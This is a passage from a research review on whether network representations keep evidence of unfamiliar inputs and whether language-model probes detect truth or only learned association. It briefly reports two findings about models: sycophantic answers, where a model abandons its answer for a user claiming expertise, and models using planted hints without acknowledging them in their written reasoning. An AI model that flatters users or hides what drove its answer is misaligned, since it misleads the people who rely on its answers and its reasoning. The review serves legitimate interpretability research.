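The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 500) produce 2.000000 and 2.000500. Anyone who knows the formula can recover both inputs exactly from the digits, so by the standard of mutual information the evidence is intact. But if *x*₁ ranges from 0 to 3 in the training data, a difference of 0.0005 is far too small for a distance-based detector to pick up, and a little noise in later calculations would erase it.

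Even recovering the prompt wouldn't show whether it was familiar, because the researcher already had the prompt. The same is true of images, and a separate model of the input doesn't necessarily do better. Li and colleagues tested an image generator trained on ImageNet to remove noise from pictures, expecting it to do this badly for unfamiliar ones. The method detected iNaturalist pictures as unfamiliar reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, where the generator could often restore pictures accurately despite never having trained on them.

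So a claim that the evidence "survives" can mean that the representation determines the input, that a probe trained on labelled unfamiliar images can find the evidence, or that a detector can find it using familiar data alone. The injectivity result concerns the first claim, which is the weakest. Li and colleagues' Oracle tests the second, but a developer needs the third, which is the strongest. In results so far, a trained linear probe can recover most of the evidence from large image networks, but detectors without labelled unfamiliar images miss much of it. Small networks trained on a few classes may well lose more of the evidence, though nobody has shown this as clearly.

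### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could start with the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, because it is small enough to train many times. They could train it with and without weight decay, then fit probes to the original image and to every hidden layer. Each probe would learn to separate dogs from the three familiar classes. Some probes should be linear and others neural networks, and the number of dogs used to train them should range from 50 to all 5,000 in CIFAR-10's training data.

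A strong probe should separate dogs well when it reads the original image, confirming that the task is possible. If the same kind of probe did badly on the last hidden layer, even with more dog images, the layers would have discarded the evidence, at least for practical purposes, and the probe's scores on the layers in between would show where. If removing weight decay restored the evidence, that would support the proposed cause. But if even a linear probe did well on the last hidden layer, the AUROC of 0.537 would reflect a poor detector rather than a collapsed representation.

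The probes should then be tested on images of frogs and ships, which were in neither their training data nor the network's. If they worked on dogs but not on frogs, the evidence would survive, but in a form that developers could use only for the kinds of image they already expect.

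## Do a language model's internal signals track support or truth?

A language model may have learned from its training text that the name "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this as an example of one association that yields two answers. They count "Chicago" as right for the city where Obama studied and wrong for the city where he was born, which is Honolulu. (The example needs a small repair. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The slip shows how easily an association produces a plausible error.)

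A signal that the model is recalling something it learned could be equally strong for both answers, so anyone who took it as a sign of correctness would trust the false birthplace too. The signal would still help expose answers with no basis in the training text, such as a birthplace for someone who never appeared in it. Researchers have found signals in hidden representations that predict whether an answer is correct, but they disagree about whether these reflect truth or something that usually accompanies it.

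### Probes for truth

According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models can judge whether their own claims are valid, and Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that simple probes of hidden states can distinguish true statements from false ones. If models had a general signal of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. But several groups, including Orgad and colleagues (2024), found that such probes often fail to transfer and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

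The question is hard to answer partly because a probe can succeed by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks earlier results by Marks and Tegmark against a classifier that sees only the words of each statement. The results hold up well for probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. These probes were 97% accurate on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, while the word-based classifier was 49% accurate. For probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the word-based classifier was 0% accurate. The probe on the 13-billion-weight model did almost as badly, at 7%, and the one on the larger model reached only 55%.

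Transfer also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they misclassified almost all negated statements, and this didn't improve until the middle layers. A high score on the statements used for training therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks truth.

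In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. They used statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its original answer after a user claiming expertise gave a different one. A probe trained on every type of example together did well on all of them.

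Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specialized directions for truth. Poor transfer between two subjects therefore doesn't rule out a general direction, though finding one may require examples of every kind of error that matters. They also found that pushing hidden representations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing them along specialized directions improved the answers. The general direction may contain information about truth without contributing to the answers.

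Results for one model may not apply to another either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A probe for a Llama model beat the baseline of always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the probe's training dataset and by 15.2 points on other datasets. The probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that baseline, on average, on other datasets.

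### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues propose that these probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something. To test this, they had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They sorted the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the person's name.

A language model uses attention to move information between the representations of different words. In "The name of the father of [person] is", earlier research suggests that the first layers gather what the model has learned about the person at the name. Attention then carries it to the last word in the middle layers, and the later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

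JS(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2

*P* and *Q* are the predictions before and after blocking, and *H* is entropy. With two possible answers, the divergence is 0.53 bits if blocking lowers the probability of the first from 90% to 10%, but only 0.01 bits if the drop is from 30% to 20%.

They called an error an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

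| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Inside LLaMA, the associated errors resembled correct answers. By layer 25, the last word's representations for different people had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, and about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last word, its representation depends mostly on the wording of the sentence, so the representations for different people stay similar. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in other networks.

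Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. They also tried two simpler scores, the answer's probability and the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Representation of the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
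| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The first column shows that a signal of recall could cut the share of wrong answers from 71% to 29%, without rejecting any correct ones, if it detected unassociated errors perfectly. But the remaining errors would look like recall, and the probability of an answer doesn't help to find them.

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers it was meant to keep, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of the questions on which it had made associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such errors to only 33%.

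Associated errors were also more common for famous people. Among people with the fewest page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A user who asks mainly about well-known people will therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be the kind these methods miss.

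### How far the sorting rule explains the result

The sorting rule selects errors for which a lot of information flows from the name, so these errors are bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that disrupting the representation of the name or the last word also affects associated errors and correct answers similarly. This check is not fully independent of the sorting rule, because the name's representation affects the answer mainly through the attention that the rule blocks.

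The detection results are better evidence. The rule makes the strength of recall a poor guide to which answers are wrong, but it would not hide a separate signal of truth. If the hidden layers contained a clear truth signal, a probe trained on labelled examples should have found it. The best probe's score of 0.69 may reflect a weak signal, and 2,000 training examples may be too few to find a subtle one.

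An answer can also depend strongly on the name without being supported by the training data. Suppose a model says that the father of an unknown man called Kowalski is also called Kowalski. Blocking the name would change that answer a great deal, though the training data may contain nothing about either man. Both models are small by current standards, and the test covered only short factual completions. It therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in these models, the probes detect the use of a learned association much better than they detect truth.

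### Correct answers that lose to another

A model that wrongly answers "Chicago" may still have the correct answer, "Honolulu", in its hidden layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using 500 factual questions. They examined questions on which the correct answer's first token did not score highest among tokens containing a letter or digit.

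At its last step, a model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden representation *h* by a list of weights *w* for that token. The selection margin is the score of the correct token *a* minus that of its strongest rival *b*:

*M* = *h*·*w*ₐ − *h*·*w*_b

If "Honolulu" scores 14 and "Chicago" scores 17, the margin is −3 and "Chicago" wins.

To find out whether the correct token was nevertheless readable in earlier layers, Ruscio and Thompson compared it with up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. They counted it as readable if its highest score in the middle layers beat the highest score of every decoy. They used three readers:

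- The logit lens applies the model's own last step to an earlier layer.
- The tuned reader first translates the earlier representation into the form that the last step normally receives.
- The trained probe learns from other questions to tell correct tokens from decoys.

As a control, they trained the same kind of probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct.

| Reader | Failures with a readable correct token, across the eight models |
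|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Control probe | 10–15% |
| All three readers agree | 10–16% |

Random guessing among nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time, close to the control's rate. The trained probe clearly did better, so the hidden layers contained some evidence for the correct answer in a sizeable minority of failures. That evidence may have been weak, since a token can outrank eight decoys and still rank far below many other tokens. The test also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so a user can't rely on it to discover that "Chicago" is wrong.

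### Raising the score of the correct answer

Ruscio and Thompson next changed the final representation so that the correct token had as much support as is typical when the model answers correctly. If *u* is the token's weights scaled to length 1 and *T* is the target, they replaced *h* with

*h* + (*T* − *h*·*u*)*u*

In the example, suppose both lists of weights have length 1 and the target is 18. The edit raises "Honolulu" by 4. If the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.5, the edit also raises "Chicago" by 2, to 19, so "Chicago" still wins. If the similarity is 0.2, "Chicago" rises only to 17.8 and "Honolulu" wins. Arithmetic on the original scores can therefore identify some edits that will fail before they are made. Every edit it marked as a failure did fail, and it missed at most four failed edits per model.

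The edit put the correct token first in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. The edit supplies the correct answer from outside, and it worked slightly less often when the answer had been readable than when it had not, so its success doesn't mean that the model had almost given those answers. Even after the correct first token, the model completed the full answer correctly in only 31–38% of the failures.

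The tests with different phrasings are more informative. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, such as "Q:" instead of "Question:". When they copied the representation entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful version into the failing one, the model predicted the correct first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a different question worked in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs, but in these tests the support for the answer came from the model itself, and changing the format was enough to weaken it.

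These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The earlier version rescaled the final representation twice instead of once, which distorted every measurement at the last step. For one Qwen model, the top token computed with this error matched the model's actual top token only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models fall into two groups, one of which hardly responds to the edit. They also treat as provisional the comparison of readable and unreadable answers in the eight models, because their software could mix up records with identical questions.

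Larger models can also fail to use facts that they can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents questions that require choosing between two scientists, along with direct questions about the facts that decide the choice. One configuration of Claude answered both direct questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These errors, which weren't due to missing knowledge, made up 61% of its wrong choices.

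### Truth and the model's own verdict

A probe trained to recognize correct answers might instead learn to recognize answers that the model would label correct. These are usually the same answers, so an ordinary test can't distinguish the two possibilities. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where they differ, using four models with up to 14 billion weights.

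Lu collected correct and incorrect answers to questions about mathematics and film actors, and asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. One model, for example, answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gave "Yes" a probability of 86%. Lu kept only answers for which the model gave "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70%. Lu took the hidden representations from the end of the answer, before the model received the question about correctness.

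The simplest probe in the study uses the difference between the average representation of correct answers that the model accepts and that of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose each answer's representation is a single number, which is 1 higher if the answer is correct and 2 higher if the model accepts it.

| Answer | Accepted by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 |
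| Wrong | 2 | 0 |

A probe trained on the 3s and 0s separates them perfectly, but it ranks a wrong answer that the model accepts above a correct one that it rejects. Lu found the same ranking in most layers of the real models. Even a probe trained only on correctness followed the model's verdict in all eight tests where it was trained on one subject and tested on the other.

Lu also separated the part of the signal associated with the verdict from the part associated with correctness. The verdict part transferred between mathematics and films in every model, but the correctness part did worse than guessing in every such test. A signal of correctness could still exist within one subject. The disagreements came from a selected set of questions, so their number doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

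Lu's result could also explain the successful transfer that Ying and colleagues found. A large model would presumably accept "A triangle has three sides" and reject its opposite, so a probe for acceptance would look like a probe for truth. Lu's result also fits the idea that probes detect recall, because a model may be more likely to accept an answer it recalls strongly. But Lu did not measure recall, so the link between recall and acceptance remains a guess.

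### Asking the model

If a model's internal signals track recall more than truth, the model might still be able to report whether it recalled an answer or guessed it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. It counts a report as real introspection only if the report reflects the model's internal state and not just an inference from the model's own output. A model that gives the birthplace of an obscure poet and then calls it a guess may only be inferring from the text that the question was hard, which another model could also do.

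The evidence on whether models can report accurately on themselves is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. But it also cites a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. None of these tests checked a model's claim to have recalled an answer against its training data.

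Confidence has a related weakness. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that four detectors that use a model's outputs track whether its answers are consistent more closely than whether they are correct. For example, a model that always gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is consistent but wrong.

Hidden states may not add much to a good output-based detector of errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information from a model's outputs into one strong detector, then added the model's hidden states. The AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. However, Merullo and colleagues found hidden representations far more useful than output probabilities for estimating how often a name appeared in the training text. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results make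 sense if hidden representations contain evidence missing from the outputs, and more of that evidence is about the training data than about truth.

### Judging the response by the information available

Another approach ignores the hidden layers and asks whether a model's response suits the information it has. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions in four equal groups:

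- questions about people, places or works that the researchers had made up
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a supplied document from which the researchers had removed the answer

Each model's overall score was a weighted average of three measures: how often it declined or qualified its answer, how often it avoided an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

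The test with documents comes closest to measuring a response to support, because the researchers controlled what information the documents contained. When the researchers restored the missing answers, the models gave them correctly 99.2% of the time. In the matching cases where the information was missing, the models declined or qualified their answers 96.6% of the time. They therefore did so because of what the document contained, rather than from a general habit of refusing. The other three groups had no such control.

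Success with documents did not predict success with facts learned in training. Amazon's Nova Pro did best on the documents but came tenth on the made-up names. Noticing that a document lacks an answer seems to be a different skill from noticing that the training data lacked one.

The other groups also provide less certain information about support. Training data can't contain facts about a newly invented person, though it may contain misleading facts about a similar name. For obscure facts, Şenol and colleagues assumed that the models would usually lack the answer, but 23.6% of responses were correct and unqualified. On 560 responses that people also judged, their automatic labels put the rate at which models held back about 14 percentage points too low, and the size of the error varied between model families. The human labels still put the same four models at the top, but in a different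 order.

The models' reported confidence was also hard to interpret. They were instructed to report zero if they had not given an answer, but depending on the model, they did so only 7% to 80% of the times they declined to answer. Some reported 95% or more, perhaps meaning that they were confident in the decision to decline.

This benchmark rewards models for holding back when information is missing, so it provides little evidence about errors that come from association. A model that confidently gave Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" could still do very well on all four groups, because his birthplace is neither obscure nor recent.

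### An experiment to separate association, support and truth

The OLMo models would be good for testing what the probes detect, because researchers can search their training text. For each answer, they could record whether it is true, how many documents state it, and how many mention the person and the answer together without stating it. Exact word matches would miss paraphrases, so another model or human readers would have to check a sample of the documents.

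The useful cases are those in which association, support and truth come apart:

| Claim | Names often appear together | Many documents state the claim | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obama was born in Chicago | Yes | No | No |
| A popular myth about a famous person | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lucky guess about an unknown person | No | No | Yes |

A probe that detects association should give high scores to the first three claims, one that detects support to the first and third, and one that detects truth to the first and fourth. Researchers would also need to ask the model for its verdict on each claim, as Lu did with four models including an OLMo, and compare claims that received the same verdict. Otherwise, a probe that detects whether the model accepts a claim could be mistaken for any of the three.

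Searching a finished model's training text can't show what caused a signal, since famous people differ from unknown ones in many ways. Researchers could instead train small models on text about invented people. Some people would appear in sentences that state their birthplace, and others equally often near the name of a city, in sentences about visits or work. A probe that gave both kinds of birthplace answer the same score would be detecting association, while one that scored only the stated birthplaces highly would be detecting something closer to support. To test for truth as well, the researchers could make some of the stated birthplaces false and include other evidence, such as family records, from which a model could work out the right one.
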